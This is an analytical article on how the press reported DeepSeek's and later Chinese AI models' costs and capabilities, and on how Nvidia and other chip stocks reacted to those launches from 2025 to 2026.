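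The larger error was to compare the cost of V3's training run with companies' total spending on AI. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the model that Karpathy and Willison used for comparison, took 30.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $62 million, eleven times as much as V3. The news agency AFP, in a story that Fortune ran as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), wrote that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing" its model, and called this peanuts next to the billions that American technology companies had put into AI. Washington Examiner's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek has US spooked as powerful new competitor* (2025) compared the figure with the billions OpenAI had spent in 2024. Quartz made a fair comparison of the number of chips used for V3 and for Llama 3, but then cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025,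 which is more than 11,000 times the cost of V3's run.

Those budgets pay for data centers, research and serving customers. DeepSeek also had to pay for much of this but left it out of its figure. The reports obscured the difference by describing the figure in words that a reader would reasonably take to include research. DeepSeek had given the cost of "official training", but DealStreetAsia's *China's DeepSeek sows doubts on Big Tech's billion-dollar AI spending* (2025) described it as the cost to "build" a model, and Dawn and AFP described it as the cost of developing one.

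Corrections could mislead in the opposite direction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. But DeepSeek shares those servers with its parent hedge fund, which uses them for trading. DeepSeek also uses them to answer customers' queries and train other models. Calling $1.6 billion the true cost of V3 would repeat the error of comparing one training run with Meta's whole budget. CNBC's *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) presented $500 million as a maximum in its headline, although its text quoted SemiAnalysis as putting the spending "well higher than $500M".

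Fortune (2025) reported that on 10 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's cost claim exaggerated and a little misleading because it seemed to cover only the final round of training. Hassabis runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but his description of what the figure covered was accurate and matched what DeepSeek had written in December.

### Doubts published the same day

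Some reporters raised doubts about the story. Dawn's article, last updated before 4 a.m. in New York on 27 January, noted that others disputed DeepSeek's account of its chips and costs. Fortune published at least two skeptical articles that day. Kahn warned that investors and critics of export controls might both be drawing shortsighted conclusions, partly because cheaper AI could increase demand for chips. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who had found the exclusion in the V3 paper. Baker argued that only a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research could do a $6 million training run.

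This is a good defense against the charge that the press concealed the problem, but readers may not have learned of it in time. Fortune published Hetzner's article at 9:00 a.m., AFP's at 1:04 p.m., Kahn's at 6:02 p.m. and McKenna's at 7:34 p.m. An investor who relied on Fortune would have read before trading began that China had caught up, but would not have read about the exclusion until after the stock market closed.

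The doubts also varied in quality. Hetzner's article included a post accusing the Chinese state of faking the low cost to damage American companies. McKenna and Kahn relayed a claim by Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SemiAnalysis believed the number of H100s was closer to 10,000. Even if Wang was right, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, as it reported. Baker's objection was much better, because Baker accepted DeepSeek's cost figure and explained what it covered. Yet McKenna's article, like many of the reports it was correcting, gave the $6 million as DeepSeek's figure for R1.

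### Opposite headlines in 2026

By 2026, reporters could choose among several outside measurements that supported opposite headlines. That spring, Caixin Global cited Stanford's AI Index to report that China had almost caught up. An editor could instead have cited CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to report that China was about eight months behind. The findings do not contradict each other, because Stanford's figure came from users' votes and CAISI's from a set of mostly harder tasks, but a headline could call either one "model performance".

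The release of Kimi K3 in July prompted more coverage. In the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". That was true on Artificial Analysis's index but not on Epoch's, which put K3 about five months behind. Chow attributed the change to new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

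In September, ABC News ran an Associated Press article, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), whose full headline said that China "closes the technology gap with the US". The article reported that K3 had ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had since fallen to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies. K3 had not changed, so it fell only because the American companies had released higher-scoring models. The reporters took the fall as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", although K3 had never led that ranking. They had other grounds for the headline, including the Stanford report and an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile", but K3's fall in the ranking was evidence against it.

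China Daily ran a milder headline in October. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to around 3%, "the lowest on record", from about 9% in May, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Further down, the article cited the AI Index's figure of 2.7% for March, which is lower than the supposed record. The two percentages evidently come from different measures, but China Daily did not explain this. Depending on which source they followed, readers would have thought the race nearly level in March or the United States still 9% ahead in May.

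China Daily's article also included reservations from Chinese experts but, like much of the American coverage, put them near the end. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools. Tang Jie said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and the basic design of AI models.

### Company scores, single rankings and whole countries

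A recurring shortcut in the coverage of both years was to report a developer's own scores as established facts. Nover wrote that R1 performed as well as top models from OpenAI and Google, without saying who had tested it. *DeepSeek's rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025) attributed the claim of parity to DeepSeek. Attribution helps, but readers still can't tell what different tests would have shown. Epoch counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek gave scores for both R1 and o1, and o1 won six. Epoch suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish results that flatter their own models. R1 did have some outside support, including tests by Scale AI that Wang told CNBC put it roughly on par with the best American models.

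Reporters also treated a single ranking as a measure of overall ability. Nover's evidence for R1's quality was its fourth place in Chatbot Arena, but R1 tied for first when that ranking was corrected for length and formatting. Reporters used Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages the same way in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) presented the June figure as the gap between American and Chinese AI, but its supporting evidence was only one model's first place in a coding ranking and two Chinese entries on LiveBench, a set of tests for language models.

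The third shortcut, treating a company as its country, is sometimes harmless. China's best model comes from a single company, so a claim that China is three months behind can be true because of Moonshot alone. The shortcut was also better supported by late 2026, when Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all had models near the frontier, than in January 2025, when the case depended largely on DeepSeek. It misleads when it is used to explain a company's success. AllSides reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. Meta published open models itself, so LeCun had an interest in that reading, but it fits the same facts.

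Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review that Western coverage often assumes every Chinese company and engineer is trying to beat America. She followed DeepSeek's researchers on X, where they seemed to regard R1 as a scientific result and were eager to discuss it with their American peers. Zhou also said the industry is hard to cover because China rarely gives visas to reporters from foreign outlets, and Chinese founders avoid the foreign press because they expect it to put whatever they say into a story about China and America. These obstacles may leave reporters more dependent on American investors and analysts, who are easier to reach.

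### Studies of the coverage

A few dozen articles cannot show how common these errors were. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations publication, reported about 70,000 media mentions of DeepSeek worldwide. That figure measures only the volume of coverage, and the article is not very careful, since it describes a fall in OpenAI's stock price when OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Few researchers have studied the coverage systematically, and their work mostly addresses related questions.

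The largest of these studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers AI news in general. Piper and Pearman collected 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and used language models to extract each article's implied lesson, such as a warning or a celebration of innovation. Cautionary lessons were more common in North American articles than in those from the other regions, and lessons about innovation or collaboration were less common. But most of the difference disappeared once they allowed for the more negative tone of North American news in general. An alarmed American headline about a Chinese model may therefore reflect that negative tone as much as any particular fear of AI.

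*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US daily newspapers, also found that coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on present uses of AI than on speculation about its future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This matters for the reporting of company scores because the developer is often the only one who has tested a model on the day of its release.

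*Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compared 27 commentaries in Chinese with 15 articles in Italian from the online editions of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, over two months in early 2025. Lupano used software to find terms that were unusually frequent compared with ordinary Chinese web text, then interpreted the passages by hand. "Chinese-style modernisation" and "non-state economy" stood out in the Chinese commentaries, which treated private companies like DeepSeek as contributors to a national project under the Party's guidance. The Italian articles were more assertive and portrayed China as a technological powerhouse. The sample is small and the interpretation is one scholar's, but the study shows Chinese official media also presenting a company's achievement as the country's, and doing so more boldly for foreign readers.

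## The January 2025 fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's share price fell almost 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, erasing a record $589 billion of its market value. According to The Edge Singapore's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, the previous record was about $279 billion, which Nvidia set in September 2024. These records partly reflect Nvidia's size. It had been worth nearly $3.5 trillion, so even a modest percentage fall meant a large dollar loss, and it accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses in the S&P 500's history. But the January fall was also Nvidia's largest in percentage terms since March 2020.

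The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 3.1%, and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Stocks outside technology did fairly well. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most US stocks rose and that the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7%.

### Which companies fell

The chipmakers lost far more than the companies that buy their chips. In the table, the figures for Nvidia and the four large technology companies come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. The other figures come from Intuition's *DeepSeek's market shock*.

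| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Data-center chips | −19% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | −17% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −11% |
| Alphabet | Develops models, buys and designs chips | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Invests in OpenAI, buys chips | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Invests in Anthropic, buys and designs chips | +0.2% |
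| Meta | Develops open-weight models, buys chips | +1.9% |

Semafor reported that Meta was down sharply, but Taboga's closing prices show that it rose.

Shares in companies that expected to power or house data centers also fell. McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that by mid-afternoon the electricity company Constellation Energy was down 20% and its competitor Vistra was down more than 25%. Texas Pacific Land, whose shares had more than doubled in 2024 on hopes of a data-center boom in West Texas, was down over 11%.

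### Two reasons to sell chipmakers

Investors could have had two reasons to think chipmakers were worth less. One was that good models need fewer chips than investors had assumed. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* said the case for investing in AI suppliers had been that more spending led to better models. DeepSeek's low reported training cost cast doubt on that.

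The other was that American developers would earn less. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for using it. If competition forced American companies to cut their prices, they might not earn back what they were spending on data centers, and would eventually order fewer chips. Kiplinger's *Stock Market Today* attributed the selling to this doubt about profits.

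The two beliefs have opposite implications for developers, who save money if models need fewer chips but lose money if they have to cut prices. The rise in Meta's shares and the small changes in Amazon's and Microsoft's fit the first belief better. However, these price changes are a poor test of the second belief, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares and the large technology companies earn most of their money outside AI. A company that cancels an unprofitable data center also saves the cost of building it, so lower expected earnings from AI could hurt its chip supplier more than the company.

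Parity with o1 would not by itself imply either belief. If DeepSeek had matched o1 using as many chips as OpenAI, investors would have learned that one more company needed many chips. American developers might also have bought more to stay ahead. To conclude that chip demand would fall, investors needed to believe that DeepSeek had matched o1 cheaply. Taboga likewise attributes part of the fall to DeepSeek's claims about efficiency rather than to R1's capabilities. The test scores still mattered, because investors could have learned little about the cost of a good model from a cheap one that performed badly.

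### Why cheaper AI can increase chip demand

Even a large gain in efficiency need not reduce chip demand, because people may use AI more when it costs less. Total demand for computing is the computing needed per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose that users run a million tasks a day and that a new method cuts the computing per task tenfold:

| | Computing per task | Tasks a day | Total computing |
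|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 units | 1 million | 10 million units |
| Use rises fivefold | 1 unit | 5 million | 5 million units |
| Use rises twentyfold | 1 unit | 20 million | 20 million units |

Demand for computing halves in the first case, doubles in the second, and stays the same if use rises tenfold. The second case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

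McKenna (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, both made this argument on the day of the fall. There was reason to expect it to apply to reasoning models because they tend to give better answers when they reason for longer, so users can spend the savings on longer reasoning as well as on more questions. Similarly, developers can use a more efficient training method to train a larger model for the same money.

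More demand for computing would not guarantee Nvidia more revenue, because its revenue also depends on its prices and market share. Kahn pointed out that Nvidia had a smaller advantage in chips for running models than in chips for training them, so competitors such as AMD might gain from a shift toward running them. Nvidia's sales could still grow if the whole market grew fast enough. Nobody knew on 27 January whether use would rise fivefold or twentyfold, so the Jevons argument showed only that investors could not infer lower chip sales from greater efficiency.

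### What event studies found

A stock can fall because of news about the company or because the whole market is falling. Economists use event studies to separate the two. They first use earlier data to estimate how the stock usually moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the stock responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose Nvidia's α was zero and its β was 2. With the S&P 500 down 1.5%, the expected return would be −3%, leaving an abnormal return of about −14%. That would somewhat understate the effect on Nvidia, because Nvidia's own fall was a large part of the index's fall. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

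*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, is the most detailed study of the episode and covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. It uses a three-factor model, which adjusts for market movements and for the usual differences in returns between small and large companies and between companies with low and high share prices relative to their book value. Seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, and the firms in the computer and electronic equipment industries had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This is much smaller than Nvidia's fall, partly because the average includes many hardware companies with little connection to AI. Among these companies, those that had discussed generative AI on earlier earnings calls did worse.

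Zhao also studied companies likely to use AI rather than supply it. Those that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained about 1.2% relative to those that had not, which Zhao values at roughly $200 billion. Investors seem to have expected cheap, downloadable models to shift some of the gains from AI suppliers to their customers.

Other studies broadly agree that technology stocks did badly, but add little about the cause. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor stocks. *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers* (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven large companies from ten days before R1's launch to ten days after, and found negative abnormal returns throughout. R1 cannot easily explain the negative returns before its launch, so either something else was already depressing these stocks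 or the study's estimate of their normal returns was too high.

R1 may also have been an unusual case. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied 47 model releases, including R1, and found some signs that American technology stocks did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. The results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall

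An event study can show that a stock moved unusually, but not which of several pieces of news moved it. In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, the journalist Timothy Lee argued that someone had more likely tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, though he acknowledged having no proof. He noted that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and that V3 was already a month old and R1 had been public for a week. Trump announced the tariff plan later that Monday, and Nvidia and TSMC did not fall again afterward, which is what one might expect if traders already knew.

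A reader responded to the first point by saying that DeepSeek had used a limited number of older Nvidia chips, which made the newest ones look overpriced. Lee's objection counters the idea that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia, but even investors who didn't believe that could worry about how many chips developers would need.

The delay may have arisen because few investors read technical reports on the day they come out. Attention to DeepSeek grew over the week. Zhao found that American searches for its name rose steadily from R1's release to a peak on 28 January, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's chart on the Sunday before the fall. That weekend, investors with millions of followers also shared the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel's 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, Emanuel had published it on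 24 January, and only 35 people had read it by the next day.

Emanuel's post both supports and complicates the usual explanation. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was only part of the post's much more complex argument, so some investors who sold after reading the post may have been persuaded by its other points about Nvidia.

The pattern of losses is harder to explain with the tariff theory. By Lee's own figures, AMD's shares fell only 6%, although TSMC makes its advanced chips too. AMD sold fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so a fear about AI spending explains the difference better than a tariff does. It also explains why shares in electricity companies fell by a fifth or more. At 1:20 a.m. in New York, eight hours before trading opened there, Fortune (2025) was already linking falls in technology stocks to weekend excitement about DeepSeek, so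 commentators did not settle on that explanation only after the American market had closed.

Zhao tested the tariff explanation by looking for unusual returns among companies that had discussed tariffs on earnings calls, and found none. But that test left out the chipmakers, so it does little to rule out Lee's theory about Nvidia.

DeepSeek was probably the main trigger, though nobody has measured how much of the $589 billion loss it accounts for. Companies were also reporting earnings that week, so Taboga treats the day's price changes as descriptive. Lee was right that DeepSeek had released no new language model over the weekend, but more investors had come to believe that its existing models mattered for Nvidia.

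### Nvidia and AI spending after the fall

By Tuesday afternoon, Nvidia's shares had risen more than 6% from Monday's close, recovering part of the loss. In March, *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025), a review by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, described the AI-related nervousness of late January as too small to derail investors' optimism. In September, BIS's *Markets shrug off trade conflicts* (2025) reported record highs for US stocks, with large technology companies doing especially well.

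AllMind AI, a financial news service, gives Nvidia's price as $142.62 before the fall, $118.42 after it and about $188 a year later. Someone who bought just before the fall and held for the year would have gained about 32%, and someone who bought at Monday's close would have gained about 59%.

Companies also kept building data centers. More than a year after the fall, BIS (2026) still described an "AI infrastructure boom". According to Taboga, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

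AI use grew even faster, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 7.49 trillion a year later, about fourteen times as many. The share held by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI slipped only from 64% to 62% over that year, but had dropped to 23% by July 2026. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's token use, and note that developers and sophisticated users are probably overrepresented.

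Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's sales the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not show how much of the growth came from lower prices. Models also became more capable during 2025, and people began using them for longer tasks that need many more tokens. Chip demand might have grown for those reasons even without DeepSeek's R1. Either way, investors who sold Nvidia because they expected chip demand to fall within a year were wrong.

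## How markets reacted to later Chinese models

None of the seven updates DeepSeek released after R1 caused a comparable market fall, according to a CNBC report that Vietnam Star carried. When DeepSeek's V4 model came out on 24 April 2026, Baptista, writing for Reuters, called the market's reaction subdued. Three months later, chip stocks fell after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and analysts began to talk about a "DeepSeek 2.0".

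### Launches before Kimi K3

On the day of V4's launch, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip companies, rose 4.3%, and Nvidia rose by about as much. That left the index up 38.6% since the end of March, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The Edge Singapore credited the day's gains in technology stocks to a sales forecast from Intel, whose shares rose 24%, and also mentioned hopes for talks between the United States and Iran. V4 may have held chip stocks back a little, but such a small effect would be undetectable alongside Intel's good news.

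The release of GLM-5.2 in mid-June raised the share price of its developer, Zhipu AI. Chang reported in the South China Morning Post that the company's shares rose 32.8% in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June. The launch coincided with a US government order suspending top American models overseas, which gave foreign customers another reason to consider a Chinese one. Nvidia's shares rose 3.5% the same day, according to closing prices from StatMuse (2026), and the chip index reached a record high a week later.

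The evidence on the 2025 launches is coarser. Nvidia's stock rose 4.9% in the first full trading week after the release of R1-0528, an update to R1, according to StatMuse. It closed at $159 on 3 July 2025, according to Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2025), and stood at about $188 the following January. Moonshot released Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking between those dates. The rise rules out a lasting fall over that period, but the stock could still have dipped briefly around either launch.

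| Launch | Developer's claim | Chip stocks | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | Close to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia +4.9% from 30 May to 6 June | Nvidia's quarterly results |
| Kimi K2, July 2025, and K2 Thinking, November 2025 | K2 Thinking ahead of GPT-5 on some tests | Nvidia about +18% from 3 July to late January | Rapid growth in Nvidia's sales |
| DeepSeek V4, 24 April 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Nvidia +4.3% and chip index +4.3% on the day | Intel's sales forecast; hopes for US-Iran talks |
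| GLM-5.2, mid-June 2026 | Zhipu's most powerful model, at a low price | Nvidia +3.5% on 15 June and +2.7% from 12 to 18 June | US order suspending top models overseas |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Competitive with Claude Fable 5 | Chip index −4.3% on 16 July; index −1.6% and Nvidia −2.2% on 17 July; index about −10% over the week | TSMC's spending plans; delayed Google model; talk of higher interest rates |

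### The July 2026 selloff

Kimi K3 had more potential to surprise investors than the earlier models. Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

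The largest one-day fall in the table is probably not a reaction to K3. Gordon dates the launch to Thursday 16 July, when the chip index fell 4.29%, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) dates it to Friday. The time difference may explain this, since Thursday afternoon in New York is already Friday in Beijing. Leon and Stamm's *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers* quotes a JPMorgan analyst who, writing on Friday morning, called K3 an "overnight headline". If the news did arrive overnight, most or all of Thursday's trading was over before American investors heard about it.

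*美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, explained Thursday's fall without mentioning K3. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, had raised its planned capital spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and investors doubted that AI spending could continue at that pace. Alphabet fell 4.4% after reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by months. A Federal Reserve official called for higher interest rates, and hedge funds had been cutting their AI holdings for weeks.

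K3 is a more plausible cause of Friday's losses. Japan's stock market closed down 4% and Taiwan's more than 6%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). That article also reports a fall of more than 6% in South Korea, but the Seoul exchange was closed for a holiday. In New York, the chip index was down 3.9% soon after trading opened. It closed down 1.6%, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25%* (2026), while Nvidia closed down 2.21%.

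By then the index had lost 18.2% since the start of July. It had already lost about 13% before Thursday and about 17% before Friday, so most of the decline happened before anyone could have reacted to K3.

Newspapers disagreed about when the chip index entered a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20% from a recent peak. 金融界 said Thursday, with the index more than 22% down, while Xinhua said Friday. Dow Jones figures in 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026) put the index 21% below its 22 June record at Friday's close, which works out to 19.7% below at Thursday's. Xinhua's date is therefore right if closing prices are used, and 金融界 may have counted from a higher price reached during a trading day. The Friday date makes K3 look more important because the news reached investors that day, but the index needed to fall only another 0.3 percentage points to cross the threshold.

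The Wall Street Journal was fairly careful about K3's role, writing that the model had "intensified a selloff in chip stocks on Friday" (quoted in the forum post *Bubble-popping jargon*). InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which relays a second Journal article, says that K3 provoked the selloff, and its headline says that the model brought down American chipmakers' shares. Leon and Stamm also wrote that K3 had triggered the selloff, although their own article describes worries about AI spending on Thursday.

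ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026), published on Friday afternoon, does not mention K3. It attributes the selloff to profit-taking after a long rise, the cost of AI investment and the prospect of higher interest rates. This is weaker evidence against K3 as a cause than it seems, because the analysts who cited profit-taking did so for an earlier article, to explain a roughly month-long slump that K3 had not started.

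The clearest signs of a reaction to K3 came from companies that compete with Moonshot. Gordon reports that Zhipu fell almost 30% in Hong Kong on Friday. A better model from a direct competitor can explain that drop more easily than TSMC's spending plans can. SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that, according to an analyst at the trading firm IG, estimates of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped by $314 billion. It also reports that Chinese chipmakers rose the following Monday, when SMIC gained as much as 5.4%.

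So investors were still reacting to Chinese models. But Nvidia fell only 2.2% on the first day after K3, about an eighth of its fall in January 2025, and some of the 2.2% drop probably had other causes.

### Large falls without a Chinese launch

Chip stocks fell further on several later days, but journalists attributed those falls to other causes. On 28 July the index fell as much as 6%, in its fourth straight day of losses. Roytburg (2026), in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, attributed the fall partly to South Korea, where the main stock index closed down nearly 11%. Many South Koreans had bought shares with borrowed money. In the week of K3's launch, brokers had demanded more cash from 1.2 million of them and sold the holdings in about 350,000 accounts. On 30 October, bad news from Intel and the PC market reduced chip companies' value by $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's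 *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*.

The fall on 5 November was larger still. By early afternoon in New York, the chip index had been down as much as 11.2%, Nvidia was down 9% and AMD was down 15%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed this to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction, and to smaller data-center companies' difficulty borrowing. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also pointed to voters' rejection of data centers two days earlier.

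Reuters did not mention a Chinese model, although Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the day before. Moonshot had also published K3's weights the day before the fall of 28 July. Chinese developers now release models so often that, by chance, many large falls in chip stocks will come soon after a launch.

The losses on 5 November also resembled those of January 2025. Chipmakers fell much further than Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which buy their chips, and suppliers of electricity equipment fell too. This is good evidence that investors feared lower spending on data centers, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese model, an election or expensive borrowing caused that fear.

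### How large a reaction would have to be to notice

Chip stocks were so volatile in July 2026 that even a substantial reaction to K3 could have gone unnoticed. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 21% that month, its worst since October 2008, according to the financial news service 智通财经's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%* (2026). It closed up or down by at least 4% on nearly half of the 22 trading days. If daily changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, was nearly 6%. Friday's fall of 1.6% was therefore small for that month, and Thursday's 4.29% was ordinary. K3 would have needed to move the index by almost 12% in a day to stand out, by the usual rule of thumb of two standard deviations.

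Averaging over several launches helps only a little. The uncertainty in an average is σ / √n, where σ is the standard deviation of a day's change and n is the number of launches. With six launches and a lower σ of 3%, the uncertainty is about 1.2%, so the average fall would have to be around 2.4% to be distinguishable from chance. A real average loss of 2% could easily go undetected, even though it would amount to $70 billion for a company worth $3.5 trillion, as Nvidia was in January 2025.

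Studies that look only at the days around a launch can also miss slow reactions. Nvidia's record fall, for example, came a week after R1's release. A longer period would catch such reactions but would also include more unrelated news, as the week of K3's launch shows.

Comparing every launch with R1 creates a different bias, because people remember R1 for the record loss that followed it. Even if investors remained as sensitive to Chinese models, most later launches would have looked mild next to it.

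### Explanations for the smaller reactions

One common explanation is that investors learned from Nvidia's recovery in 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling the DeepSeek selloff a "massive overreaction". Investors who sold during it had a good reason to hold or buy the next time. Some seem to have done so in July 2026. Xinhua credited the index's partial recovery on 17 July to institutions buying after the fall, and 第一财经 reports that investors put $6.4 billion into South Korean chip funds that week and $2.8 billion into Taiwanese ones.

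The 2025 episode is a useful guide only if the causes of the recovery are still present. According to InternetUA's summary of the Journal, technology stocks recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced enormous investments. In July 2026, investors worried that such spending could not continue. Matt Britzman, an analyst quoted by Leon and Stamm, said the big AI spenders would need to reassure investors before chip stocks could return to their highs and stay there.

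Another explanation is that investors already expected more good Chinese models, so share prices reflected them before V4 came out. Even an impressive model may not move prices if investors saw it coming. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Baptista that V4 had followed a predictable path and that the arrival of new competitors was "now baked into valuations". Few American investors had known the company behind R1, and the model changed their beliefs about what a good model cost. By the time V4 came out, the company was famous and investors had long awaited its next model, which did not clearly surpass other Chinese models.

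This explanation also fits the stronger reaction to K3, which arrived sooner than Amodei and others had expected. But it can be made to fit almost any outcome afterward, by calling a launch expected if prices barely moved and surprising if they fell. Testing it properly would require a record of what investors expected before each launch. Amodei's forecast is a start, but he runs a competing company, and investors may have expected something else. By Epoch's measure, K3 was close to the existing trend for Chinese models, so a well-informed investor could reasonably have been less surprised than Amodei.

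A third reason to stay calm is the Jevons argument that cheaper AI increases total demand for chips. In *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, Lango (2026) noted that Moonshot ran short of GPUs soon after the launch and took this as a sign that cheap models strengthen demand for GPUs. The shortage shows that more people wanted to use K3 than Moonshot could serve. However, export controls limit the chips a Chinese company can buy, so Moonshot might have run short even if worldwide demand had been weak.

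Investors do not seem to have widely accepted the Jevons argument that cheap, capable models increase chip sales. If most had, K3 should have raised Nvidia's shares, or at least not worried anyone. In early August, 智通财经 still listed open models that need less infrastructure among the reasons investors doubted chip stocks. Financial News' *DeepSeek shock?* (2026) reported that South Korean opinion was also divided on whether K3 would hurt or help the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix. The 2025 recovery and investors' expectation of fewer surprises therefore explain the smaller reactions better than a general belief in the Jevons argument does.

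## What chipmakers gain from describing China as close behind

The belief that a Chinese company had cheaply matched an American model was probably the main cause of Nvidia's record loss of market value in January 2025. Yet for the rest of that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, kept saying that China was close behind the United States in AI, and used this to argue that Washington should let Nvidia compete in China. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, and its smaller rival AMD had a similar interest.

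### The case for selling chips to China

The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese AI is close to American AI, even though the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022.
2. The controls have therefore failed to hold China back.
3. They cost American chipmakers sales and leave the Chinese market to Huawei, which can use the profits to improve its own chips.
4. The United States should therefore let American companies sell in China again.

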